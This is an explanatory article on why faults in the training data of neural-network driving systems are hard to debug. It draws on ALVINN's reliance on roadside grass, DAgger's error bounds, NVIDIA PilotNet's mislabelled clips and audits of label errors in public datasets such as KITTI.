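# The difficulty of debugging the training data of neural-network driving systems

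## How a network learns to drive from recordings, and what a fault in the data is

A neural-network driving system is car software in which a neural network makes some or all of the decisions about how the car moves. The network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The function that turns what the car senses into steering, speed or a planned path is called the driving policy. Programmers can write a policy by hand as rules, but since the late 1980s some have instead trained one by recording a demonstrator's driving and adjusting the weights until the network's output resembles what the demonstrator did. The demonstrator, called the expert, may be a person or another program. A policy trained this way contains no line of code for stopping at a red light. What the car does there depends largely on the recordings, so a fault in its driving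 may come from a fault in the recordings.

Systems of this general kind are in wide use. Tesla sells one as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires the driver to keep watching the road. *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* (Lambert, 2026) reports 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, including owners who paid once, up front. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) also lists a robotaxi service in seven US metropolitan areas, with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area and growing unsupervised operation in the other six. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had opened driverless rides to the public in 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September alone, or about 357,000 a week, according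 to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). These figures don't show how much of the driving is decided by a network rather than by hand-written code, and outsiders mostly depend on what each company discloses about that.

### Training by imitation

The simplest way to train a policy from recordings is behaviour cloning. Each training example pairs a recorded situation x with the action a that the expert took in it. The action is the example's label, the answer that the network should learn to give. Training looks for the weights θ that make the average error over all N pairs as small as possible:

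L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(π_θ(xᵢ), aᵢ)

Here π_θ is the policy with weights θ, and ℓ measures how far its prediction is from the recorded action, for instance as the squared difference between the two steering angles. The training program computes the error on a batch of examples, finds the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes the changes, and moves on to the next batch.

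Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, built a plain system of this kind to find out how much data such training needs, and described it in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. In their system, x consists of images from three cameras, the car's current speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and a coded navigation command such as "turn in 50 metres". The label is a list of 15 points that the car passed through in the next three seconds. Their largest training set held 8,192 hours of driving, which is about 295 million images per camera at ten images a second. The training went through the whole set twice.

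The formula has no term for safety, traffic law or the reason behind an action. It also averages the error over all the recorded driving, most of which is uneventful. In the NVIDIA data, 91.8% was lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. Suppose a change in the weights brought the predicted path 1 centimetre closer to the recorded one in lane keeping, made it 20 centimetres worse in lane changes and did not affect turns. The average error would still fall by about 0.3 centimetres (0.918 × 1 − 0.03 × 20), so training would favour the change. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes this trade-off between common and rare cases as a particular hazard of imitation learning, and cites an experiment in which training on more data made a policy generalise worse.

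A recording also shows only one response to each situation. A driver who waited behind a parked van might have gone round it just as safely, but the recording doesn't show that option. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026) lists this as a basic limit of imitation, along with noisy or ambiguous demonstrations that give the network inconsistent training signals.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

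The older way to build a self-driving car is modular. Stanley, which won a 2005 driverless car race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, used about thirty software modules in six layers, as Tampuu and colleagues recount. In such a design, one module detects objects, another works out where the car is, another plans a path, and another turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can read the data that passes between them. If the car drives into a parked van that is missing from the list of detected objects, the detector failed. If the van is on the list but the planned path runs through it, the planner failed. Some modules may themselves be networks with faulty training data, but engineers at least know which module to examine first.

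Developers train an end-to-end system as a whole, from sensor input to driving output, without such separately designed parts. Tampuu and colleagues illustrate the advantages with a car hidden in darkness whose headlights reflect off other objects. A network that works from the full image can learn to use the reflection, whereas a planner that receives only a list of object positions cannot. They also describe how much work a modular system requires to handle even a ball rolling into the road. The perception engineers must first decide to detect balls, and the control engineers must then assign the ball different penalties on a residential street, where a child may follow it, and on a motorway, where hard braking may be the greater danger.

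When an end-to-end network goes wrong, an engineer has few intermediate outputs to read. Karl Iagnemma, a research scientist at MIT who founded the automated-taxi company nuTonomy, called such a network "a fairly inscrutable function" in MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, published soon after a fatal Tesla crash in Florida. Hybrid designs keep recognisable stages for tracking, mapping and prediction but train them together, so engineers can still inspect some intermediate outputs.

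NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) observes that industry has moved towards end-to-end training, but acknowledges that the resulting systems remain brittle in rare and dangerous situations, where training examples are sparse. Naumann and colleagues describe the move as a shift in emphasis from software integration to data engineering, and debugging therefore shifts towards the data too.

### Tests, distribution shift and shortcuts

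Developers first check a policy against held-out data, which are recordings kept out of training. Naumann and colleagues set aside 2% of their data for adjusting the system and 2% for the final test, and drew the training, adjustment and test data from separate geographical areas. Without that separation, a network could score well by recognising a street it had already seen. They also gave each part a similar mix of road types, daylight and speeds. This is sound practice for measuring average performance, but it makes data faults harder to find, because a condition that is rare in the training data will be just as rare in the test. If the same fleet and labelling software produced both, they will also share the same errors, and a network that reproduces those errors will be scored as correct.

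An open-loop test compares a network's predictions with a recording while the network controls nothing. Suppose a recorded car enters a bend and the network predicts a path 20 centimetres too far to the left. The test measures this error, but the next image still shows the road from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test the network drives, on a road or in simulation, so the next image shows the road from 20 centimetres too far left, and small errors can compound. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) concludes that a low error on held-out recordings is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a policy can drive.

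Closed-loop tests also have weaknesses. *DriveE2E* (2025) notes that open-loop tests are efficient and use real trajectories, while the usual closed-loop simulations often have hand-designed scenarios and their traffic may behave unrealistically. *DriveE2E* instead replays recorded traffic around a simulated car, which makes the traffic realistic but unable to react to the car. Open-loop and closed-loop scores do not always diverge. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Baniodeh and colleagues that found them fairly well aligned.

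A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a network meets on the road and those in its training data. Tampuu and colleagues give the standard example of an expert who always drove near the centre of the lane. A network trained on those recordings has no examples of how to get back from the edge, but will need to do so when its own errors carry it there.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. For example, in every recording of a stop at a red light, another car might already be waiting at the line. A network that stops for the waiting car and ignores the light would predict all of these stops correctly, but it would run a red light at an empty junction. Held-out recordings from the same collection would not expose the shortcut, because they also show a car waiting at every red light.

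### Four kinds of data fault

The simplest fault is that the recordings contain too few examples, or none, of a situation the car will meet. There is no faulty example to find, so a developer has to think of the situation before noticing that it is missing. Collecting more data of every kind fixes this only slowly. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* cites work by Zheng and colleagues (2024) in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones.

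The Chinese carmaker XPeng takes a related approach in *X-Foresight* (2026). Its training program picks moments near strong acceleration, braking or swerving more often than moments of steady cruising. This helps with emergencies in which the driver reacted sharply. It helps less when the driver saw trouble early and slowed gently, because that recording looks almost like cruising.

Another fault is a wrong label, where the data includes the situation but attaches a false answer to it. Software usually computes these answers from position measurements or maps, and it can err. Naumann and colleagues derived their "turn" and "lane change" commands automatically from map data and expected a small proportion to be noisy. They checked for errors by comparing two estimates of each turn's angle, traced the rare disagreements mostly to odd road layouts, and judged after manual inspection that the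 errors did no significant harm. When NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* team trained on the car's raw measured positions, sensor noise often disrupted the training, so they switched to smoothed values of acceleration and curvature. The team also found that annotators of existing driving datasets had watched the whole video, and that some of their written explanations cited later events, which a network could not yet see while driving.

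Another kind of fault is a cue that happens to accompany the right action, which a network can learn as a shortcut. Every image may be genuine and every label correct, so checking examples one at a time will not find the fault, which lies in how they relate to one another across the set. Camera images contain an enormous number of such coincidences. The car's own recent movement is an especially strong one, and a network that relies on it may show causal confusion, acting on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on its cause. Naumann and colleagues left past motion out of their network's input because it "can overwhelmingly indicate future states".

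The last kind of fault is an accurate recording of driving that the network should not copy. If a driver rolls slowly through a stop sign, the label records exactly that, and training scores a network well for doing the same. *Alpamayo-R1* describes imitation as only a proxy for the real goal, which is to serve the purposes behind the expert's actions. Whether a given recording is faulty depends on how the car should drive, and people can disagree about that. Most drivers exceed speed limits a little, and a car that never does may annoy or even endanger those behind it. One solution is to stop imitating the disputed part of the behaviour. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* does this with speed. Its network learns the path from demonstrations but picks among candidate speeds with a separate scoring function that its developers based on physical safety constraints.

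These kinds of fault overlap in practice. When the recordings lack some situation, the network still produces an output there, often based on a cue that worked in other situations.

### Why nobody can fix a data fault like a bug

A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary code changes the line responsible, runs the program again and sees within minutes whether the failure is gone. The change may break something else, but the programmer can read the code that depends on it. A trained network has no such line to change, because its response to a stop sign depends on a great many weights, most of which also affect its response to traffic lights, parked vans and rain. Those weights were set during training by millions of examples, each of which changed them slightly.

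The effect of any one example also depends on the others. For example, a data set of millions of examples might include 1,000 approaches to stop signs, with the driver rolling through in 900 of them. Deleting 100 of those 900 lowers the share of rolling stops only from 90% to 89%, so the network will probably still roll through. Deleting all 900 creates a different fault, because the 100 good examples left are too few to cover stop signs well.

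In some training methods, the weight of each example depends explicitly on how many similar examples the data contains. Tampuu and colleagues describe a scheme by Hawke and colleagues that divides the range of steering angles into bins and gives each example a weight equal to the width of its bin divided by the number of examples in it. This keeps the many examples of straight driving from outweighing the rare sharp turns, and Hawke and colleagues found it so effective that they needed no artificial extra data. But if an engineer deletes half the examples in a bin because they look faulty, the weight of each remaining example doubles, including any faulty ones the engineer missed.

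To test a correction to the data, a developer has to train the network again. The starting weights and the order of the examples usually involve chance, so two networks trained on identical data will differ somewhat, and the developer has to separate the effect of the correction from these random differences. Training the existing network a little further on a few new examples takes less computation, but it also changes weights that other behaviours depend on, so the developer has to recheck driving that was fine before. Data attribution methods estimate how much each example contributed to a given behaviour. They are meant to narrow the search for faulty examples, but the developer still has to retrain the network to confirm an estimate.

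The usual remedy is to add more data, and on average it works. Researchers often find that error follows a power law, proportional to x^c, where x is the size of the training set and c is negative, so each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same fraction. If c were −0.1, for example, that fraction would be about 7%. The law describes the average over all situations, but a particular fault may shrink much more slowly, or grow, if the new recordings contain it in the same proportion as the old ones.

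### How long it would take to watch the data

Finding the faults by watching the recordings would take one person years. XPeng trained *X-Foresight*, a network that predicts future camera images as well as the car's actions, on about 280,000 hours of driving, in 34 million clips of up to 30 seconds. A person watching full-time, for 2,000 hours a year, would need 140 years to see the footage from one camera once. Watching the views from all seven of the car's cameras in turn would take 980 years. Even the 4.1% of the data that XPeng classes as rare road layouts, such as ramps, roundabouts and toll stations, would take nearly six years for one camera. NVIDIA's 8,192 hours would take about four years for one camera and twelve for all three.

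A large company could still do this job by hiring 140 people, who could watch a single view of the XPeng set in a year, and playing the clips faster would reduce the work. Companies mostly use software instead. XPeng automatically tags its clips with nearly 200 kinds of scenario, which makes it easy to count toll stations but doesn't help find situations that nobody thought to create a tag for.

Human viewers would also miss a lot. The label is a string of coordinates, but viewers would see the video, where they would not notice that a path is 30 centimetres off or half a second late. They would have trouble noticing what is missing from the recordings. They also could not tell from any single clip that a cue accompanies braking in 90% of clips when it should do so in 60%, and no one could keep count from memory across 34 million clips. Viewers would be best at spotting bad driving, because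 it is visible in the video, provided they agreed on what counts as bad.

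## ALVINN, 1989 to 1993: good driving left out the situations the network needed

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was one of the first neural networks to steer a vehicle on real roads. Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, developed it from the late 1980s for the Navlab, a Chevrolet van carrying a video camera, a laser rangefinder and several computers.

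The network was tiny by present standards. In the version Pomerleau described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a computer shrank each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels and passed the 960 brightness values to five hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplied every input by a weight, added the results and turned the sum into a single number. These five numbers went to 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network had 960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950 connection weights.

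The label for each image was a smooth hill of values across the 30 output units that peaked at the correct steering direction. A unit d places away from the peak had the target value e^(−d²/10). Slightly different road images therefore had slightly different labels, which made the task easier to learn. When the network drove, the van steered in the direction at the centre of the hill of output values.

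In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau had started with a larger network of 29 hidden units and 46 outputs, which also received a laser image. He trained it on 1,200 road scenes drawn by a program, because real images from enough different conditions would have been hard to collect. After 40 passes through the set, the network came within two output units of the correct direction on about 90% of new artificial scenes. It also steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a metre per second.

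But the network could learn only from the roads that the program drew. Pomerleau found that when these curved less than the test road, the network handled sharp bends poorly. A missing situation is the simplest kind of data fault, and drawing sharper bends would have fixed this one. A program that could draw multi-lane traffic or open country, however, would have been too complex to be practical.

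Pomerleau noticed in advance that even this first network could learn a shortcut. One output indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and the network received that output as an input with the next image. Because the correct value rarely changes between images, the network could have scored well by copying the input without using the image. To prevent this, Pomerleau set the input to random values early in training.

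### Two gaps in a good driver's recordings

Pomerleau then replaced the artificial scenes with live camera images. While a person drove the van, the computer trained the network on these images by behaviour cloning, using the driver's current steering as the label.

Pomerleau warned in the first ALVINN paper that a network would need training examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake. Better drivers make fewer mistakes, so recordings of their driving contain fewer of these examples.

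The other problem came from the order of the images. On a long straight stretch, training on one image after another shifts the weights towards steering straight ahead. This can undo what the network learned on earlier bends, an effect researchers now call catastrophic forgetting.

One way to record recoveries is to have the driver swerve on purpose. Pomerleau considered and rejected this in his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992). Someone would have had to switch off the training whenever the driver steered away from the centre and switch it on again for the return, or the network would have learned to swerve off the road. The driver would also have had to swerve in many conditions, which would have been slow, and dangerous in traffic.

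### Shifted images and a buffer of 200 scenes

Pomerleau instead used software to make the missing examples. From each camera image it produced 14 more, seven showing the road as if the van were further left and seven as if it were further right, in steps of 25 centimetres. To keep the perspective correct, the software moved nearby ground at the bottom of the image further than distant ground at the top. Engineers now call this augmentation, which means making extra training examples by altering recorded ones. Augmentation can add distortions that act as false cues, a problem that came up again with NVIDIA's PilotNet.

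Each shifted image needed a new label, because the driver's own steering would have kept the displaced van off-centre. The thesis explains the correction. The software assumed that the driver was heading for a point on the road a fixed distance l ahead, and calculated the arc that would take the displaced van to the same point. If the van would miss the point by a sideways distance d when driving straight ahead, the radius r of the arc is

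r = (l² + d²) / (2d)

For example, suppose the driver is heading straight for a point 20 metres ahead, and the software shifts the view by half a metre. The turn radius is then r = (400 + 0.25) / 1, or about 400 metres, which is a gentle turn. Pomerleau compared the formula with measurements of real drivers. At 50 km/h, people who were one metre off course steered back with radii between 511 and 1,194 metres, and the formula gave 594.

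To keep the network from forgetting bends, the computer held a buffer of 200 examples and trained on all of them in every cycle. Each cycle added the camera image and its 14 shifted copies, which replaced 15 old examples. Pomerleau chose ten of the 15 to remove by picking those on which the network had the lowest error. On a long straight road these would mostly be images of straight road, so images of bends would stay in the buffer. The network could steer by itself after about 50 cycles, which used about 50 camera images and took five minutes of driving at 4 miles an hour.

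Drivers occasionally steer the wrong way for a moment, and the network will usually have a high error on those examples because they conflict with the rest. If only the examples with the lowest error were removed, the bad ones would stay in the buffer until the network learned to reproduce the mistake. Pomerleau therefore picked the other five examples to remove at random. A bad example then has about a 2.5% chance (5 in 200) of being removed in each cycle, however high its error, so it stays for about 40 cycles on average. In a training run of 50 cycles, this limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, especially since each wrong movement of the wheel also affects the labels of 14 shifted copies.

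In the thesis, Pomerleau replaced this with a simpler rule, which dropped the examples whose removal would bring the average steering direction in the buffer closest to straight ahead. The thesis also describes a road test of the whole remedy, in which he trained three networks on 150 metres of cycle path that ended in a long right-hand bend, then let each drive another 100 metres. The network trained on unaltered camera images without a buffer soon drove off the right side of the path. The network trained with shifted and rotated images but no buffer stayed on the path, averaging 28.9 centimetres right of centre with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimetres. The network trained with both averaged 2.7 centimetres right of centre, with a standard deviation of 14.8 centimetres.

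All three networks trained on the same number of images, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. Pomerleau tested only one network per method, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gaps between them are large.

An open-loop test could have missed the fault because, as Pomerleau points out, a human driver never makes drastic steering mistakes for the network to recover from. To record the van's actual path, he had it drip water from a tube and measured how far the trail was from marks along the centre of the road.

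### How small errors compound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, also at Carnegie Mellon, worked out how much harm small errors can do when a policy drives in closed loop. Suppose a policy makes T decisions in a row, each with a cost between 0 (good) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert in a situation the expert would encounter. The total expected cost J then satisfies

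J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T appears because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake. The other appears because that mistake may take the car into situations missing from the recordings, where the policy may make another mistake at every remaining step.

At ALVINN's 25 images a second, 40 seconds of driving is 1,000 decisions. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the bound allows the equivalent of 100 extra worst-possible decisions over that time, and 400 over 80 seconds. If the car always recovered within five decisions, the expected extra would be at most 0.5 over 40 seconds and 1 over 80. The bound describes the worst case, and real policies often do much better, because the camera images from a slightly off-centre car usually still resemble the training images.

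In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A policy trained by ordinary behaviour cloning drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The next policy learns from these examples and all the earlier ones, and the process repeats. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with limited further error, the bound for DAgger grows in proportion to T instead of T². In a test with the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, extra laps by a human driver did not improve a policy trained by plain imitation, because the laps were so similar. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

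Pomerleau had to choose the shifts in advance, whereas DAgger collects corrections where the policy goes wrong. However, DAgger has to let a half-trained policy drive, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a road. A human expert also has to steer correctly while the car doesn't respond to their steering, which is difficult.

### Grass, guardrails and a bridge

Shifting an image changes the van's apparent position but doesn't add objects that were never in front of the camera. Pomerleau notes in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1992) that a typical four-minute training run included few or no passing cars. On the highway, the van often swerved slightly towards or away from cars, depending on how bright they were against the background.

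Pomerleau's thesis largely supports the often-told story that ALVINN learned to steer by the grass beside the road and failed at a bridge, where there was no grass. Pomerleau trained a network on a stretch of highway with grass all along the left side. The grass appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image. The larger the triangle, the further left the van was, and the more it needed to turn right. The network gave large weights to the pixels in the upper corners and largely ignored the centre and bottom of the image. On 32 test images with a guardrail on the left, its steering error was more than double its average for the full set of 180.

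A network trained in this way drove about four miles of the highway by itself. It then swerved sharply when it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge, and the safety driver took over. Pomerleau attributes the swerve to the barriers but doesn't say whether this was the same network whose weights showed the reliance on grass. The missing grass is therefore a plausible but inferred cause of the swerve.

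Pomerleau doubted that a longer training drive would have solved the problem. Bridges are so rare that relying on the grass could still lower the average error. Training harder on images where the network and the driver disagree would increase the influence of the bridges, but also of the driver's mistakes.

The solution made the grass an unreliable cue. In three out of every four presentations of a training image, the program either changed the brightness of an existing patch, such as the grass, or painted in a new one. It placed these patches mostly towards the upper corners, where guardrails and passing cars tend to appear. It based the shape of new patches partly on the network's weights, so that they would disrupt the network's output as much as possible for their size. The correct steering stayed the same, and the network came to rely mainly on the line at the left edge of the lane.

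Pomerleau also tried adding ordinary random noise, which alters each pixel independently, but this made the steering worse. The noise hid the thin lane lines but left the large patch of grass visible, so the network relied on the grass even more.

With the modelled patches, the network steered about as well on the guardrail images as on the rest. It crossed the bridge, and its longest drive covered 21.2 miles, during which 14 cars passed the van without disturbing its steering. That drive ended when the road's width changed significantly, which the patches had not been designed to cover. Two other drives were slightly over ten miles.

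### What the weights revealed

Pomerleau could see the reliance on grass because the network was small enough for its weights to be drawn. Each hidden unit has one weight for each of the 960 pixels, so its weights can be printed as a 30-by-32 grid. A light square means that a bright pixel there raises the unit's output, and a dark square means that it lowers the output. In the five hidden units of a network trained on a two-lane highway, Pomerleau found diagonal bands that matched the yellow centre line and the white line at the right edge.

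*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes another failure, which Pomerleau explained by analysing the network's hidden units. The network had learned to follow a dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on the left. The analysis showed that the network had only weak detectors for the road itself and steered mostly by the ditch.

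Even at this size, pictures of the weights did not reveal every fault. In the thesis, Pomerleau trained a network on a road with no left turns, without shifting the images, and could see little wrong in its weights. The fault became clear only when Pomerleau tested the network on images with the road at many positions and angles. When the road required a left turn, the network strongly suppressed the correct output.

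Neither technique carries over well to the large networks in modern cars. All of ALVINN's hidden units connected directly to the image and the steering outputs. In a network with dozens of layers, most units receive their input from other units, so their weights don't form a picture of the road, and what they respond to depends on all the layers before them. A network with a billion weights is also about 200,000 times the size of ALVINN. Varying the input systematically was practical for ALVINN because two numbers, the road's position and its angle, described most of what mattered. A busy junction has too many relevant details for an engineer to try every combination.

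## NVIDIA PilotNet, 2015 to 2020: wrong labels and a network that steered by image distortions

A team at NVIDIA in Holmdel, New Jersey, developed PilotNet, a research system for steering a car by camera, from 2015. It followed the same basic approach as ALVINN, with far more data and a much larger network. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version with about 250,000 weights and about 72 hours of recorded driving. Three cameras behind the windscreen recorded the road, and the label for each image was the driver's steering at that moment. On a typical local trip in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads, the car steered itself about 98% of the time.

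Four years later, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) described what had gone wrong during development. By then PilotNet trained on millions of images and produced a path of 100 points, one metre apart, for a separate controller to follow. On highways it could go about 500 kilometres between human takeovers, up from about 10 in the early versions. The paper is NVIDIA's account of its own system, and it reports mistakes openly but gives figures for only some of them.

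Some early failures came from situations missing from the training data. Before the team had a car it could control by computer, it tested a network on a small wheeled robot, which drifted off a cycle path after a few tens of metres. The training images included sideways shifts like ALVINN's, but none showed the robot pointing in the wrong direction. The team added rotated images, each with a steering correction, and the robot stayed on the path.

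Another failure came just before a public demonstration at the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. The team had recorded training data on the demonstration course in December, during an unusual spell of rain. When the sun came out, the car drove worse. Then the fencing and banners around the course changed, and the car failed to stay in its lanes. The team recorded more data in the new conditions and retrained the network on site, after which the car carried hundreds of passengers without trouble. The network may have been steering partly by the banners, as ALVINN steered by grass, but the new data also contained different light, and the team didn't test which cue had mattered.

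### A jittering path and a flat learning curve

By 2020 PilotNet's labels depended heavily on human work. Labellers watched the recorded video and cut it into clips by manoeuvre, such as keeping to a lane, changing lane or merging. They also marked the edges of the lane, and software set the car's intended path midway between them. A labeller could make a mistake at either stage. For example, if the first second of a lane change ends up in a lane-keeping clip, the network may learn to drift over the line.

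The predicted path sometimes jiggled from side to side between one image and the next. The car still drove reasonably well, because it was too heavy to follow a path that changed many times a second, but its overall performance suffered. The team eventually traced the jitter to mislabelled training data. When they removed the bad labels, the path became steadier and the performance scores rose.

Bojarski and colleagues don't say how many labels were wrong, in what way, or how they produced jitter. Conflicting labels are a likely cause. If two nearly identical images have labels half a metre apart, the network can fit both only by responding to some tiny difference between them. On the road, such differences come and go from one image to the next, causing the path to shift.

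The other symptom appeared in the learning curve, a plot of performance against the amount of training data. More data should improve performance, but at NVIDIA it often stopped helping after a certain point. The team found that corrupt training data was often responsible. Each time they uncovered bugs, performance began to rise again and levelled off at a higher point. A plateau can also have a harmless explanation, that the network is too small to use the extra data, which is easy to check by training a larger one.

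Adding data does not dilute bad labels if the new data has the same proportion of them. A flat curve is a helpful warning because nobody has to suspect a particular fault to notice it, but it does not show which clips to check.

### Why the car still drives with bad labels

Bojarski and colleagues write that deep networks "tend to hide bugs". An engineer can set a fair number of a network's weights to zero, and the network will usually still give a usable output. Because of this robustness, a network with mistakes in its design or training often seems to work but performs worse than it should. Mistakes in ordinary code can have the same effect, but they often stop the program or produce an obviously absurd result.

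A network trained on squared error learns to predict roughly the mean of the labels attached to similar images, so a few wrong labels may barely change its output. Suppose that 2% of the labels on straight motorway put the path one metre too far left. The mean moves by 2 centimetres, which no passenger would notice.

Now suppose that the data contains only 50 clips of a lane that narrows and ends, and that 20 of them have the same one-metre error. The mean for those 50 clips moves by 40 centimetres. A car 1.9 metres wide in a lane 3.6 metres wide has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so this shift uses up nearly half of that. Yet 20 bad clips among many thousands hardly affect the average error. This fits the team's experience that a few mislabelled clips of critical situations could cause unexpected failures.

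Some errors are also hard to notice from the car's driving. PilotNet's first version processed 30 images a second, so if one prediction was too far left and the next too far right, the car hardly changed course. Random errors therefore largely cancel out, but errors that are always in the same direction do not. The team therefore considered diagnostic tools more important than the design of the network. One of these tools was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the network's output.

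### Flagging clips where the network disagrees

The team's main tool for finding wrong labels was a trained PilotNet. After labellers had checked each other's work, the team ran the network on the newly labelled clips and flagged those where its path differed greatly from the label. The most experienced labellers then reviewed these clips and relabelled the bad ones. The team called this "bad appling", after the saying that one bad apple spoils the barrel.

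The method works because a network trained on mostly correct labels predicts roughly the right path, so an isolated mistake stands out. It also greatly reduces how much video experts have to watch. The team also checked new data by adding it in small batches, training a preliminary network with each batch and comparing it with the previous version. If performance fell, they examined the new batch. This narrows a fault down to one batch, but requires a training run for each batch.

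A disagreement can also mean that the label is right and the network is wrong. This often happens in difficult situations, which the network most needs to learn, so a developer who automatically deleted every flagged clip would make the data worse.

The company comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device for ordinary cars, filtered some of its training data too strictly. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.10*, a 2025 version of its software, a filter had been excluding 78% of low-speed images from the training of the network output that detects the car ahead. The company relaxed the filter to exclude 52%, and reports that the network became significantly better at detecting stopped cars.

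A more basic weakness of bad appling is that it misses errors the network has learned. Suppose labellers regularly place the lane centre 30 centimetres too far left wherever the right-hand edge line has worn away. A network trained on their labels will predict paths with the same error on such roads. Its predictions will match the faulty labels, so the tool won't flag them. If one labeller marks the centre correctly, the tool may flag that clip instead.

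*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found consistent errors of this kind in Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, two public datasets that label objects with three-dimensional boxes. Sensors observe a moving object at slightly different times and therefore in different positions. A car travelling at 25 metres a second, for example, moves 2.5 metres in a tenth of a second. Some boxes were misplaced by up to 2.5 metres, and the errors were worst for fast-moving objects. Since the error depends on how the object moves, a network could learn to reproduce it.

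The researchers corrected the boxes by requiring each object to follow a physically possible path that also matched the timing of the sensor data, a check that does not rely on a network trained on the same labels. NVIDIA's team also recommends independent checks. To test the software that adjusted images for different camera positions, they photographed a scene from two known positions, transformed one image to match the other and subtracted one from the other. The difference was close to zero wherever the software had transformed the image correctly.

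### How many labels are wrong in public datasets

NVIDIA did not publish an error rate for PilotNet's labels, but outsiders have audited several public driving datasets. Those datasets are used to train object detectors, and their labels are boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists, so the error rates don't apply directly to labels that are paths. The audits still show roughly how much labellers miss and how many of those omissions software can find.

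In February 2020 the computer-vision company Roboflow (2020) hand-checked 15,000 images released by Udacity, an online school whose students were using them to build an open-source self-driving car. It found problems in 4,986 images, or 33%. Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no label. Some labelling boxes were duplicated, far too large or drawn around nothing. Nobody had labelled anything in 217 images that showed cars, trucks, street lights or pedestrians.

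Checking every image by hand becomes impractical as datasets grow. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a program called Fixy that ranks likely missing labels for people to check. Fixy runs an object detector on the recordings and links the detector's boxes over time into tracks, each following one object. It then scores each track that no human labelled by how plausible it is, given the sizes and speeds of labelled objects.

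In an example from the paper, the detector finds an unlabelled truck at two successive moments. The program compares the volumes of the two boxes and the truck's speed with those of known trucks, and assigns them likelihoods of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21. The score is the average of their logarithms:

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

A false detection that changes size or jumps about would have lower likelihoods and therefore a lower score, so the truck would rank above it.

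Kang and colleagues tested Fixy on a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which a leading labelling firm had annotated. A manual search found missing labels in 32 of 46 scenes. Among Fixy's ten highest-ranked suggestions per scene, 69% were real omissions, compared with 32% to 39% for hand-written rules. In one carefully checked 15-second scene from a private dataset, people had missed 24 objects, and Fixy found 18 of them. It also found a motorcycle that an internal audit had overlooked. The motorcycle was close to the car but visible for less than a second because other vehicles hid it.

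Fixy did somewhat better on the private data, where 76% of its top ten suggestions were real errors. Kang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the detectors. The detector used on the private data had trained on labels that experts had audited, while the one used on the public data had trained on Lyft's noisier labels. The two datasets differ in other ways, and the private result comes from a single scene, so this is only weak evidence that errors in training labels make a flagging tool less effective.

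A larger audit, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence. People relabelled the 7,481 training images of KITTI, a widely used dataset of German streets, and at least 11 of them judged each object. The number of labelled objects rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. In Cityscapes, another dataset of street scenes, it rose by only 5.1%.

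By the audit's looser standard, KITTI lacked 22,710 boxes, but some of these may not be errors. The original annotators had deliberately marked some regions as areas to ignore, and many of the added objects are tiny. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose type was at least 80% certain, the number fell to 961, or 2.4% of the original labels. Whether the rest count as errors depends on how far away a car needs to detect objects.

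Detectors trained on the original KITTI labels seem to have learned the omissions. One of them, RT-DETR, scored 78.5 out of 100 when tested against those labels and 27.3 against the corrected ones. The score of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from a written description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 with the corrected labels. It had probably been detecting real objects all along, which were scored as mistakes because the original labels omitted them. A flagging tool built on the KITTI-trained detector would probably miss many of the same objects the annotators missed.

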